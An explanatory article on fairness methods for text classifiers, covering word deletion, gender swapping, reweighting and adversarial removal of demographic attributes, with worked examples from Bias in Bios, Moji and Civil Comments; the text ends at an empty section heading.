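# Why fairness methods struggle on text, and why labels for protected attributes are a bottleneck

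## What are the four kinds of fairness method, and what does each one need?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories. Online forums use classifiers to flag abusive comments, and employers use them to match candidates with jobs. Like any program that learns from examples, a text classifier can work better for some groups of people than for others. Fairness methods are techniques for measuring and reducing those differences. The groups are mostly ones that discrimination law recognises, and the characteristics that define them, such as sex, ethnicity, religion or disability, are called protected attributes. A protected-attribute label records one of these attributes for a particular text.

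Researchers usually sort fairness methods by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training process, and post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model. Counterfactual methods are instead based on whether the model would have made the same decision about a person if that person had belonged to another group. The four kinds differ considerably in what a developer needs to use them.

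### A classifier that reads biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built an example that later work has used repeatedly. They collected short online biographies, removed the opening sentence, which names the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. For instance, a classifier should predict "nurse" from a biography that mentions years of experience in patient support and diabetes. Recruiters already search the web for candidates by hand in roughly this way. If a program does this for them and fails to recognise a surgeon's occupation, it leaves that surgeon off the recruiter's list.

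Most classifiers of this kind work in two steps, which *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) describes. An encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a small final layer turns the representation into a score for each occupation. The classifier predicts the occupation with the highest score. More recently, practitioners have also started to prompt a large language model directly.

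Suppose a test set contains the biographies of 100 surgeons, 80 men and 20 women. The classifier correctly labels 64 of the men and 12 of the women as surgeons. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true cases that the classifier labels correctly, so it is 64/80 = 0.80 for men and 12/20 = 0.60 for women. The difference, 0.20, is the TPR gap.

The numbers in this example are round, but real ones look similar. De-Arteaga and colleagues' simplest classifier, based only on which words occur in a biography, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it identified correctly. In the round example, their share falls from 20% to about 16% (12 out of 76). The researchers also simulated using each classifier's correct picks as the next one's candidate pool, and the underrepresented gender's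 share shrank further at each step.

### Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds

The TPR gap measures one of several kinds of unfairness. Here, Y is the true label (1 for a surgeon, 0 for anyone else), Ŷ is the classifier's prediction, and A is the group, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) is the share of women the classifier labels as surgeons.

Demographic parity requires the classifier to give the positive answer equally often in both groups, whatever the truth:

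P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take the truth into account. Equal opportunity compares only the people who really are surgeons, and so requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = 1)

Equalised odds adds the same condition for everyone else, so that the false positive rates, the shares of non-surgeons whom the classifier wrongly calls surgeons, must match as well:

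P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

The TPR gap is the amount by which a classifier misses equal opportunity:

TPR gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = 1)

With 28 occupations instead of one, researchers compute a gap for each occupation. All of these are group fairness criteria, which compare rates between groups, not individual decisions.

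Improving a classifier on one criterion can make it worse on another. If the 100 surgeons are part of a pool of 500 men and 500 women, and the classifier wrongly labels 5% of the non-surgeons in each group as surgeons, it labels 85 men (17%) and 36 women (7.2%) as surgeons in total, a demographic parity gap of 9.8 percentage points. A perfect classifier would eliminate the TPR gap, but it would label 16% of the men and 4% of the women as surgeons, which widens the demographic parity gap to 12 points. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity partly because it rules out even a perfect predictor wherever the true outcome is more common in one group. They also point out that a firm could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match.

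Equal opportunity also has a weakness, because it assumes the recorded labels are correct. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of arrest records, which partly reflect where the police patrol. Equalising error rates against such records leaves the original unfairness in place. A person's stated occupation is a fairly safe label, much safer than a past manager's judgement of who was a good hire.

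Published gaps are also hard to compare because papers compute them in widely varying ways, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) complain in *fairlib*. De-Arteaga and colleagues subtract one gender's rate from the other's, while Leteno and colleagues compare each group with the whole population. The surgeon classifier recognises 76 of 100 surgeons overall, so women fall short by 0.20 under the first definition and 0.16 under the second.

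### Where each method intervenes

Pre-processing changes the training data before the model is trained. If the data had the same 80-to-20 split among surgeons, a developer could discard 60 of the men's biographies or count each woman's biography four times, then train the model as usual. The developer must be technically and legally able to alter the data, as *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022) notes. Altering the data also does not guarantee a fair model, which *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) gives as a reason for adjusting the outputs instead.

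In-processing changes what the model learns from the texts without changing the texts themselves. In adversarial training, a common technique, a second network learns to predict the protected attribute from the main model's representation, while the main model learns to predict occupations and to make the second network's predictions fail. Leteno and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective, which becomes prediction error + β × dependence. Dependence measures how closely the representation used for the task is tied to one that encodes the protected attribute, and β sets how much weight dependence gets relative to accuracy.

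Post-processing adjusts a trained model's scores or decisions without changing the model itself. For the surgeons, the simplest version lowers the score that a woman's biography needs until the classifier recognises 16 of the 20 women, which raises their rate to 0.80. Hardt and colleagues showed how to find the adjustment of this kind that reduces performance least. Their method is attribute-aware, meaning that it needs each person's group at decision time. Attribute-blind methods don't need the group at that point, but they still learn their adjustment from labelled examples.

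Counterfactual methods compare a person with a hypothetical version of the same person who belongs to a different demographic group. Kusner and colleagues call a decision fair if it would be the same for both. Checking this requires a causal model, which specifies what the protected attribute influences and how. For text, researchers mostly use a shortcut. They swap identity words, such as "she" for "he" or "Muslim" for "Christian", and check whether the answer changes. Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies altered in this way to the training set, with the task labels unchanged. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) instead builds the comparison into the training objective.

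The boundaries between the four kinds are loose. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) classify counterfactual data augmentation as pre-processing because it changes the training data. Shen and colleagues classify removing gender information from a trained model's representations as post-processing because it happens after training. For a developer, though, this removal is more like in-processing, since both require access to the model's internals.

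That kind of access, to a model's weights or representations and not only to its outputs, is white-box access. It is one of six things that a method may need:

| Method | Labels in training | Labels at decision time | Labels for evaluation | White-box access | Retraining | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing (resampling, reweighting) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| In-processing | Yes, for most methods | Usually no | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least of the final layers | No |
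| Post-processing, attribute-aware | Yes, to fit the adjustment | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Post-processing, attribute-blind | Yes, to fit the adjustment | No | Yes | No, if the model gives out scores | No | No |
| Counterfactual, by swapping identity words | No, but a list of words | No | Only to measure group gaps | Only if it changes the training objective | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual, from a causal model | Yes | Usually yes | Yes | Not applicable: it trains its own predictor | Yes | Yes |

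All four kinds of method need labels for protected attributes, at least for evaluation. Group fairness measures need complete demographic information in both training and evaluation, as Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) stress in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of what to do without it. A developer can swap words without recording anyone's gender, but must know which surgeons are women to check whether the TPR gap has closed. Research software is also designed for labeled data. The toolkit by Shen and colleagues, which implements 14 methods, requires three fields for any new dataset: the input, the correct answer and the protected attribute.

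White-box access matters more now than when most of these methods appeared. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) observe in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* that commercial models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude return only the output text and at best some probabilities, which rules out most established ways of making a language model's classifications fairer.

### What sets text apart from a table of data

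Much of the general research on fairness was developed on tabular data. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) surveyed 33 methods, 32 of which used the same extract from the 1994 US census, a table with 48,842 people and 15 columns. One of those columns is sex, and a developer can delete it. That does not solve the problem, because other columns can act as proxies, which are features from which someone can guess the attribute. For example, an address may reveal a person's ethnicity. But the developer knows which column held the attribute and can check the remaining columns one by one.

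A biography has no column for gender. Gender shows in the first name and pronouns, but also in many other words that don't state it. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) found "presiding" and "pledged" overrepresented in Wikipedia biographies of men, and "cooking" and "danced" in those of women. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and titles from biographies, a neural network still guessed the subject's gender correctly 68% of the time in a sample where chance gives 50%. They concluded that deleting every word correlated with gender would not be feasible.

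In text, unlike in a census table, it can also be unclear whose attribute is meant. It may belong to the author, to the person the text describes, or to a group the text only mentions. Dinan and colleagues add the person the text addresses. They trained a classifier to guess the author's gender, and it was right 78% of the time on that task but only 47% of the time on the gender of the person described. A classifier trained on the person described carried over much better, scoring 70% on its own task and 68% on authors, so the signals do overlap.

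The three datasets most often used to test fairness methods for text differ on this point. In Bias in Bios, the attribute belongs to the person described. The dataset has 397,340 biographies from 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, with a quarter of all biographies held out for testing.

In the Moji dataset, the task is to tell whether a tweet is happy or sad, and the correct answers come from emoji that were then removed from the tweets, as *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) explains. The protected attribute is the author's ethnicity, and dialect (African American English or Standard American English) is used as a stand-in for it. A tweet from the underlying collection, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), begins "IMA PAY OOMFS FONE BILL". No word in it names a group, so the only signal is in the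 spelling and grammar. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) cautions, about the same collection, that people outside a group may also write in the language associated with it.

*Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) reports that Moji has 100,000 tweets for training and 8,000 each for development and testing. The training set is deliberately skewed, with 40% happy tweets in African American English, 40% sad tweets in Standard American English, and 10% for each of the other two combinations. A model that predicted sentiment from dialect alone would be right on 80% of the training tweets but only 50% of the test tweets, where the four combinations are equally common.

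Civil Comments, a dataset of 1,804,875 comments, concerns the groups that a text mentions. Hired readers rated each comment for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released the ratings with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), and also had readers label the identities mentioned in 450,000 of the comments. The comments come from English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Readers judged 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that refer to gay people. A classifier can therefore reduce its errors by treating the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, but this makes it more likely to flag inoffensive comments about gay people, whatever group the writer belongs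 to.

A method that does well on one of these datasets may lack what it needs on another. Swapping identity words suits Civil Comments, where those words cause the problem. In Bias in Bios, swapping covers names and pronouns but misses the long tail of other words, and Moji has hardly any words to swap. Attribute-blind post-processing depends on how easily the group can be inferred from the text. Xian and colleagues note that a language model can easily infer it in both Bias in Bios and Civil Comments, so success on those datasets is weak evidence that the method will work on texts where the group is harder to infer.

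## Why does editing or rebalancing the training text leave bias behind?

A classifier that sees mostly male surgeons during training learns to treat signs of maleness as evidence that someone is a surgeon. Before training, a developer can weaken this link by deleting the words that reveal a person's gender, adding copies of each text with those words swapped, or changing how much each group counts. All three methods reduce bias on at least one measure, but none closes the TPR gap on Bias in Bios, largely because gender shows in many more words than any list contains.

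### Deleting identity words

De-Arteaga and colleagues explain their task with the biography of a nurse called Nancy. The table shows how different edits change a shortened version of that biography, to which an invented last sentence has been added. The deletion row uses their list of first names, pronouns and titles. The first swapping row uses the pairs of pronouns and titles that Chen and colleagues used. The last row assumes a longer list that also covers names and family words.

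| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| None | She graduated with honours in 1998. Nancy has years of experience in patient support and diabetes. She is a mother of two and volunteers at a women's clinic. |
| Deletion | graduated with honours in 1998. has years of experience in patient support and diabetes. is a mother of two and volunteers at a women's clinic. |
| Swapping, short list | He graduated with honours in 1998. Nancy has years of experience in patient support and diabetes. He is a mother of two and volunteers at a women's clinic. |
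| Swapping, longer list | He graduated with honours in 1998. Anthony has years of experience in patient support and diabetes. He is a father of two and volunteers at a men's clinic. |

Deletion leaves "mother" and "women's" in the text, which are enough to guess Nancy's gender. A longer deletion list would catch those two words but not "patient support", which is a weak clue to gender because most nurses in the data are women. The phrase is also good evidence that Nancy is a nurse, so deleting it would make her occupation harder to recognise.

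Across the whole dataset, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that deleting the gender words narrowed the TPR gaps and left accuracy roughly unchanged, but some occupations still had very large gaps. For their simplest classifier, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women was still 0.74 after the deletion, down from 0.85, so the classifier still tended to miss women in occupations where women were already rare.

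After the deletion, a neural network still predicted gender correctly 68% of the time. The test used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so the network could not simply infer gender from occupation. The words it relied on most were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation classifier also gave "women" more attention weight once the pronouns were gone. The researchers compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a curtain but still have to roll out a carpet, because the sound of a player's shoes can reveal their gender.

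Deleting words that reveal gender helps some occupations more than others. Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to tell nurses from dentists in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions* (2021). Masking names and gender words reduced the gap in true positive rate for nurses from 19.1 to 6.2 percentage points. The gap for dentists fell only from 4.7 to 3.8, a change smaller than the variation between training runs. They also point out that a developer has to mask the data and retrain the model for each additional attribute.

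Several researchers have tried longer word lists. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, call the original Bias in Bios list "very limited" and add many more gender words and names. Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *NLPGuard*, instead find the words that most influence a classifier's predictions, then ask crowdworkers or a language model which of them refer to any of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law. In a toxicity classifier, 23% of the most influential words did. Editing the training data cut the classifier's reliance on these words by 60%, and accuracy rose slightly. However, this result measures how much the classifier depends on identity words, not whether error rates became more equal between groups.

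Longer lists also help little when the clues are individually weak. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports that models still guessed applicants' gender with 63% accuracy after the researchers replaced all names and pronouns in letters for a medical residency programme with female ones. Masking the adjectives, verbs and nouns that helped most lowered accuracy only to 60%. The signal was modest even before masking, at 57% on a score that counts both genders equally, but it was spread over so many words that removing the strongest ones made little difference.

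Résumés can contain much stronger clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), researchers added languages, hobbies and activities to anonymised résumés and asked language models to guess the writers' ethnicity and gender. The models identified ethnicity almost perfectly when the résumé listed languages, and they inferred gender mainly from hobbies and activities. Removing the languages may not be enough either, because *Beyond the Name* (2026) held the listed languages constant and models still recovered the intended group at a rate of 0.757. In at least the first study, the researchers planted the clues, so ordinary résumés may reveal less.

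### Swapping identity words

Counterfactual data augmentation trains the classifier on both the original biographies and gender-swapped copies. "She" and "he" then occur equally often with every occupation, so neither word helps predict the occupation.

Swapping doesn't balance words outside the list. Suppose a training set has 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and 100 surgeons, 20 of them women. Every biography contains a pronoun, and the word "women's" appears in half of the women's biographies and none of the men's. Before swapping, "she" appears in 90% of the nurses' biographies and 20% of the surgeons'. After swapping, it appears in 50% of both. But "women's" appears in 45% of the nurses' biographies and 10% of the surgeons' both before and after, because swapping copies it unchanged. The classifier can still use "women's" as evidence that someone is a nurse and not a surgeon.

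Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, work out when changing the gender words would be sufficient. They edit texts at the moment of prediction and not during training, but their analysis also helps to explain what swapping can achieve. They assume that once the occupation is known, the rest of the text says nothing more about gender. A model that has learned from skewed data then differs from an unbiased one only by a fixed shift for each gender:

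log-odds of "surgeon" = log-odds from the occupational content + λ(gender)

λ(gender) = log [P(gender | surgeon) / P(gender | not a surgeon)]

In the earlier pool of 500 men and 500 women, women were 20% of the surgeons and about 53% of everyone else. Female pronouns would therefore multiply the odds of "surgeon" by 0.20/0.53, or about 0.38, and male pronouns by 0.80/0.47, or about 1.7. Swapping makes each pronoun equally common among surgeons and non-surgeons, so both factors become 1 and the bias disappears. But the biographies don't meet the assumption that the remaining text is unrelated to gender within an occupation, because De-Arteaga and colleagues' network could predict gender even among people with the same occupation.

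### Resampling and reweighting

Rebalancing leaves the text alone. In reweighting, the developer multiplies the model's error on each training text by a weight, so that texts from a rare group count for more. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, use this weight for a text with task label y from group g:

weight(y, g) = n(y) / (|G| × n(y, g))

Here n(y) is the number of training texts with that task label, n(y, g) is the number of those that belong to group g, and |G| is the number of groups. For 80 male and 20 female surgeons, each man's biography gets a weight of 100/(2 × 80) = 0.625 and each woman's gets 100/(2 × 20) = 2.5, so each gender has a total weight of 50. Resampling is meant to produce the same balance by discarding or duplicating texts.

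The balance has to hold within each task label. When Han and colleagues made men and women count equally only across Bias in Bios as a whole, the TPR gap fell only from 16.0 to 15.6 percentage points. (The gap is a root mean square over the 28 occupations, which gives large gaps more weight.) Using the formula above reduced the gap to 9.7 points, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.4%. They also gave every combination of occupation and gender the same total weight, so that the few rappers counted as much as the many professors. This reduced the gap to 7.4 points, but accuracy fell to 74.7%.

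Unlike swapping, reweighting affects words that nobody has listed. In the example with nurses and surgeons, women now make up half the weight in both occupations, so "women's" accounts for 25% of the weight in each, and the word no longer helps distinguish nurses from surgeons. The same is true of any other word to the extent that it only signals gender.

Some of the gap remains because reweighting doesn't change how men and women in the same occupation differ. De-Arteaga and colleagues show that true positive rates would be equal if those differences did not exist:

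P(text | man, surgeon) = P(text | woman, surgeon)

They suggest this may not hold because men and women may present themselves differently or specialise in different parts of an occupation. If women surgeons write more about teaching and men more about operating, a classifier can still mistake more of the women than the men for professors, however much weight the women's biographies get.

Dialect seems to cause a similar problem in the Moji tweets. Han and colleagues removed the artificial link between dialect and mood by reweighting the training data. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.0%, but the gap only fell from 31.0 to 21.5 points. They argue that a model that ignores differences in how groups use language can be biased even when it is trained on balanced data.

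### Testing swapping and rebalancing on each other's measures

Researchers have often tested each method only on the measure it was designed to improve. To check other measures, Chen and colleagues compared swapping, oversampling, undersampling and reweighting on the same data. They further trained two language models, BERT and ALBERT, on each task. For Bias in Bios, they blanked out the occupation but kept the rest of each biography's first sentence, which made the task easier than the original.

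They measured two gaps. The statistical gap is the ordinary difference in true positive rate between the real men and women in the test data. The causal gap is the difference in that rate between two versions of the same test biographies, one with male words and one with female words. The table gives the results for BERT in percentage points, averaged over three training runs. Each gap is again a root mean square over the 28 occupations.

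| Method | Accuracy | Statistical TPR gap | Causal TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.64% | 7.47 | 1.46 |
| Swapping | 95.65% | 6.49 | 0.14 |
| Oversampling | 95.69% | 6.16 | 0.81 |
| Undersampling | 94.95% | 5.26 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting | 95.51% | 4.63 | 0.38 |
| Undersampling and swapping | 95.09% | 4.67 | 0.13 |
| Reweighting and swapping | 95.78% | 4.60 | 0.15 |

Swapping removed about 90% of the causal gap but only 13% of the statistical gap, a change about as large as the variation between runs. The causal result is not very surprising, since the test swapped the same words as the training did. Reweighting cut the statistical gap by 38% and the causal gap by 74%. Combining the two methods gave low scores on both measures but left more than 60% of the original statistical gap.

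The two gaps can even have opposite signs. An uncorrected classifier recognised female physicians 10.5 points more often than male ones, yet changing a physician's biography from male to female wording lowered the recognition rate by half a point. The classifier also recognised female pastors 1.3 points more often than male ones, but female wording lowered the rate for pastors by 8.8 points.

Chen and colleagues investigated where the difference comes from with a simpler classifier, which adds up a weight for each word in a biography. After training it, they multiplied the weights of the gender words by different numbers. Both gaps grew as the multiplier increased. When it was zero, the causal gap was zero for every occupation, but the statistical gap remained for most occupations.

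The causal gap has to be zero in that case, because the two versions of a biography differ only in the listed gender words, and those words no longer affect the score. The statistical gap compares biographies of different people, which differ in many other words too, so the remaining gap must come from those other words. Some of them may be proxies for gender, like "husband", and others may reflect real differences in what men and women in an occupation do. Either way, the classifier misses more people of one gender, and swapping pronouns can't fix that.

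On the toxicity data, reducing one gap often widened the other. Chen and colleagues trained BERT on 42,523 comments from Civil Comments that clearly mention women or men. With no correction, BERT labelled comments about women toxic 2.8 points less often than comments about men (the statistical gap). But changing a comment's wording from male to female made BERT 0.9 points more likely to call it toxic (the causal gap). Swapping reduced the causal gap to 0.25, but the statistical gap rose slightly to 3.0. Reweighting halved the statistical gap to 1.4 but raised the causal gap to 1.4.

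Even a perfect classifier would have a statistical gap of about 2 points on this task, because 10.0% of the comments about women in the training data are toxic, compared with 12.1% of those about men. Combining reweighting with swapping gave a statistical gap of 1.8 and a causal gap of 0.3.

The stage of training at which the text is edited also matters. Chen and colleagues tested a version of ALBERT whose developers had swapped gender words in the general text used for its initial training. After they trained it on ordinary biographies, both gaps were slightly larger than for standard ALBERT. Tokpo and colleagues tested three ways of reducing gender bias in general-purpose language models, including gender-word swapping, and found that none consistently made the resulting classifiers fairer.

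### Ungrammatical sentences, missing words and false facts

Word lists ignore context, so they often produce strange sentences. In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) give examples from an existing swapping method on Bias in Bios, which turned a woman's "Bachelor and Masters" of Accountancy into "Spinster and Mistresses". In another biography, it changed "Laura" to "Anthony" but kept "teaching herself" to program, because the list did not contain "herself". The pronoun "her" is also hard to swap because it sometimes corresponds to "his" and sometimes to "him". Chen and colleagues used a grammar tagger to decide which. Tokpo and colleagues warn that deleting words can also break the grammar of the training text, so that the model learns from sentences unlike those it will see in use.

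Lists can also leave out entire groups. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, note that earlier lists excluded "Black" and "white" because the words usually refer to colours. Age is hard to list because people express it in so many ways, such as saying they were born 25 years ago. Most lists consist of male and female pairs, so they omit non-binary people.

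Names are a particular problem because one name can signal several attributes. If a developer replaces "Jamal" with "Sue" to change the gender, the apparent ethnicity probably changes too. If the classifier's answer changes, the developer can't tell which attribute was responsible. Leaving names alone is no better, as the third row of Nancy's table shows.

Swapping gendered words can produce text that is grammatical but false. Qian and colleagues' system turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a King Victor who never existed. Such errors may be harmless in a sentiment classifier, but Qian and colleagues advise against using the text to train a system that detects misinformation. In Nancy's biography, swapping words with the longer list made Anthony a volunteer at a men's clinic. No word list can settle whether the biography would have said that if Nancy were a man.

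English is one of the easier languages for this kind of editing, because it marks gender mainly on pronouns. In German, many job titles have male and female forms, such as "Lehrer" and "Lehrerin" for a teacher, and the surrounding articles and adjectives must agree. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models and found that gender was still easy to recover even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewriting. For one model, the words that helped predict gender included "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (goal-oriented), neither of which has a gendered form.

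### How the number of versions grows

Swapping between two genders doubles the dataset, and each further attribute multiplies it again. Two genders, five ethnicities and five religions give 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 combinations, so each text needs 49 extra versions. For 400,000 biographies, that is 19.6 million extra texts. If a text mentions two people whose attributes can change independently, it has 50 × 50 = 2,500 combinations.

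Many of these versions would also have little value. Most professional biographies don't mention religion, so a developer varying religion would either produce identical copies or have to invent a religious detail. Qian and colleagues kept the dataset the same size by choosing one identity word and one new attribute at random for each text and replacing the original with the result. However, the model then sees only one of the possible alternatives for each text.

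### Rewriting by language models

Training models to rewrite text was an early attempt to improve on word lists. Qian and colleagues paid 524 crowdworkers to rewrite short texts so that a person's gender, ethnicity or age changed, then trained a model on the resulting 98,583 pairs of texts. The model's rewrites were closer to human ones than those of two rule-based tools, one of which had produced the ungrammatical phrase "kiss him friends cheek".

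Training on the rewritten text made classifiers more consistent. In one comparison, the share of answers that changed when the rewriter altered a person's identity fell from 4.7% to 3.2% on average. But that test used the same rewriter as the training, so it can't reveal bias in words that the rewriter leaves alone. These include words such as "surgeon" and "pink", which are only statistically associated with a gender. The researchers excluded them because they wanted to break those associations rather than reproduce them.

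Human rewrites are expensive, so Tokpo and Calders tried to generate the training pairs automatically. A user supplies one pair, such as "she" and "he", and the system finds other gendered words and their counterparts. It then swaps them, corrects unlikely words and trains a rewriter on the result. The system found "herself" and "himself", which the earlier list had missed, but it also made mistaken pairs, such as "human" with "female" and "Jesus" with "Mary".

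Developers can now ask a general-purpose language model to do the rewriting. *CoBA* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to break texts into simple statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and to build new texts from them that counteract a bias in the data. *CoBA* then added these texts to the original training set.

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) swaps the gender words in each sentence, then uses a Llama 3 model to rephrase it with more context. The method discards the 30% of rewrites on which the model being corrected is most uncertain. This largely solved the fluency problem. On a test of whether BERT ranks meaningful sentences above meaningless ones, plain swapping lowered its score from 79.9 to 68.4, while the new method lowered it only to 78.7. However, the new method did no better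 than plain swapping on the Bias in Bios TPR gap. This is roughly what we would expect from the earlier results, because fluent sentences can still contain the same clues to gender.

Better editing does help with the problem swapping is meant to solve. Matton and colleagues prompted a language model to change only the parts of a text that express an attribute, then averaged a classifier's predictions over the versions. In many cases this came close to the performance of a model trained on balanced data. The prompt could be extended to hobbies, family details and career history, but someone would then have to decide which facts about the person should change.

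Machine-written text may also introduce bias. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that bias, measured on Bias in Bios, grew in language models trained on synthetic text. A developer who replaces a large part of the training data with rewrites should therefore measure the group gaps again.

### What rebalancing needs

The results suggest that rebalancing is a better choice than swapping for narrowing group gaps. It produces no broken sentences, requires no word list and weakens clues that nobody has thought of. It can also shorten training, as it did for Han and colleagues, whose rebalanced models took 70–80% of the usual time. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which rebalancing produced smaller group gaps than in-processing or post-processing.

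The weight formula contains n(y, g), the number of texts with a given task label from a given group, so a developer needs a protected-attribute label for every training text to calculate it. Bias in Bios has these labels because De-Arteaga and colleagues could infer gender from third-person pronouns, but a first-person résumé contains no such pronouns. For toxicity, Chen and colleagues could use only around 3% of Civil Comments, because the rest either had no identity labels or did not clearly mention one gender.

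Even with complete labels, rebalancing would not work for many attributes at once. Combining the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios with the 50 combinations of gender, ethnicity and religion from the earlier example would give 1,400 groups. The training data contains only about 900 rappers, an average of 18 per combination, and many combinations would probably have none. If a group has only a few texts, a developer can give them a very large weight, but the model may then learn the peculiarities of those few people. Reweighting cannot help a group that has no texts.

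## Why does removing a protected attribute from a model's representations often fail?

Rebalancing weakens the link between gender and occupation in the training data, but gender usually remains easy to predict from the classifier's representation of each biography. Several methods therefore try to remove gender from the representation. If the representation didn't depend on gender, no decision calculated from it could either. In practice, these methods rarely remove gender completely, and they often damage information that the task needs. Making gender harder to predict from the representation also doesn't reliably reduce the TPR gap.

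### How adversarial debiasing works

Adversarial debiasing trains the encoder and the layers that predict the occupation, here called the task classifier, together with an adversary that predicts gender from the representation. At each training step, the adversary's weights move so that it predicts gender better, and the task classifier's weights move so that it predicts occupation better. The encoder's weights move so that the task classifier does better and the adversary does worse. The encoder and task classifier therefore minimise a combined loss:

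combined loss = task loss − λ × adversary's loss

The weight λ sets how much hiding gender matters compared with predicting occupations. Suppose the adversary gives the correct gender a probability of 90%, so its loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. If the task loss is 0.30, the combined loss with λ = 1 is 0.30 − 0.11 = 0.19. Suppose a second encoder lowers the adversary's probability to 50%, a loss of 0.69, but raises the task loss to 0.35. Its combined loss is −0.34, so training favours the second encoder. With λ = 0.05, the combined losses are about 0.295 for the first encoder and 0.315 for the second, so training favours the first, which reveals gender.

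*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) uses a common shortcut, a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. When the networks make predictions, the layer passes the representation on unchanged. When corrections travel back through the networks, it multiplies the adversary's correction by −λ, so the encoder changes in a way that hurts the adversary instead of helping it. This lets a developer train all three networks in one ordinary run.

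Adversarial training is unstable because each network keeps changing the problem that the other has to solve. The combined loss is also lowest when the adversary is confidently wrong, but anyone could then recover gender by reversing its answers. With λ = 5, Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment classifier never rose above chance, and with ten adversaries they could not train it at all. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) warns that the wrong settings quickly make training diverge. *BLIND* (2022) abandoned adversarial training as a comparison for its own method because it was too unstable.

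### Testing the adversary with a fresh attacker

When training does work, the adversary's accuracy falls to about 50%, which looks like success. To check, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's representations. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same data.

They did this for two tasks on Twitter: telling happy tweets from sad ones, and telling whether a tweet had mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the author's ethnicity (inferred largely from dialect), gender and age. All the datasets were balanced, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

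| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without debiasing | Attacker's accuracy after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Ethnicity | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Ethnicity | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For sentiment and ethnicity, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, while the attacker's was 56.0%, rising to 59.7% on 166,000 new tweets. For gender and age, the adversary's accuracy was again close to 50%, but debiasing had removed only a small part of the leakage. One likely reason the attacker does better is that it trains on fixed representations, while the adversary has to learn from representations that keep changing.

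Rare words seem to account for some of the remaining leakage. Elazar and Goldberg compared tweets that nearly all of ten attackers classified correctly with tweets on which the attackers were split. The words found only in the first set were significantly rarer. They suggest these words appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to lose their link to one demographic group. A larger adversary, a higher λ or several adversaries sometimes reduced the leakage, but no setting worked best in every case and none eliminated it.

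There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that an attribute is gone when an adversary can predict it no better than chance. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves, for a simplified case with linear networks, that an adversary can be equally inaccurate on the outputs of two encoders even though one still passes on gender information. That encoder can also separate the occupations by a wider margin, so training may select it.

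### Does the leaked information carry over to new texts?

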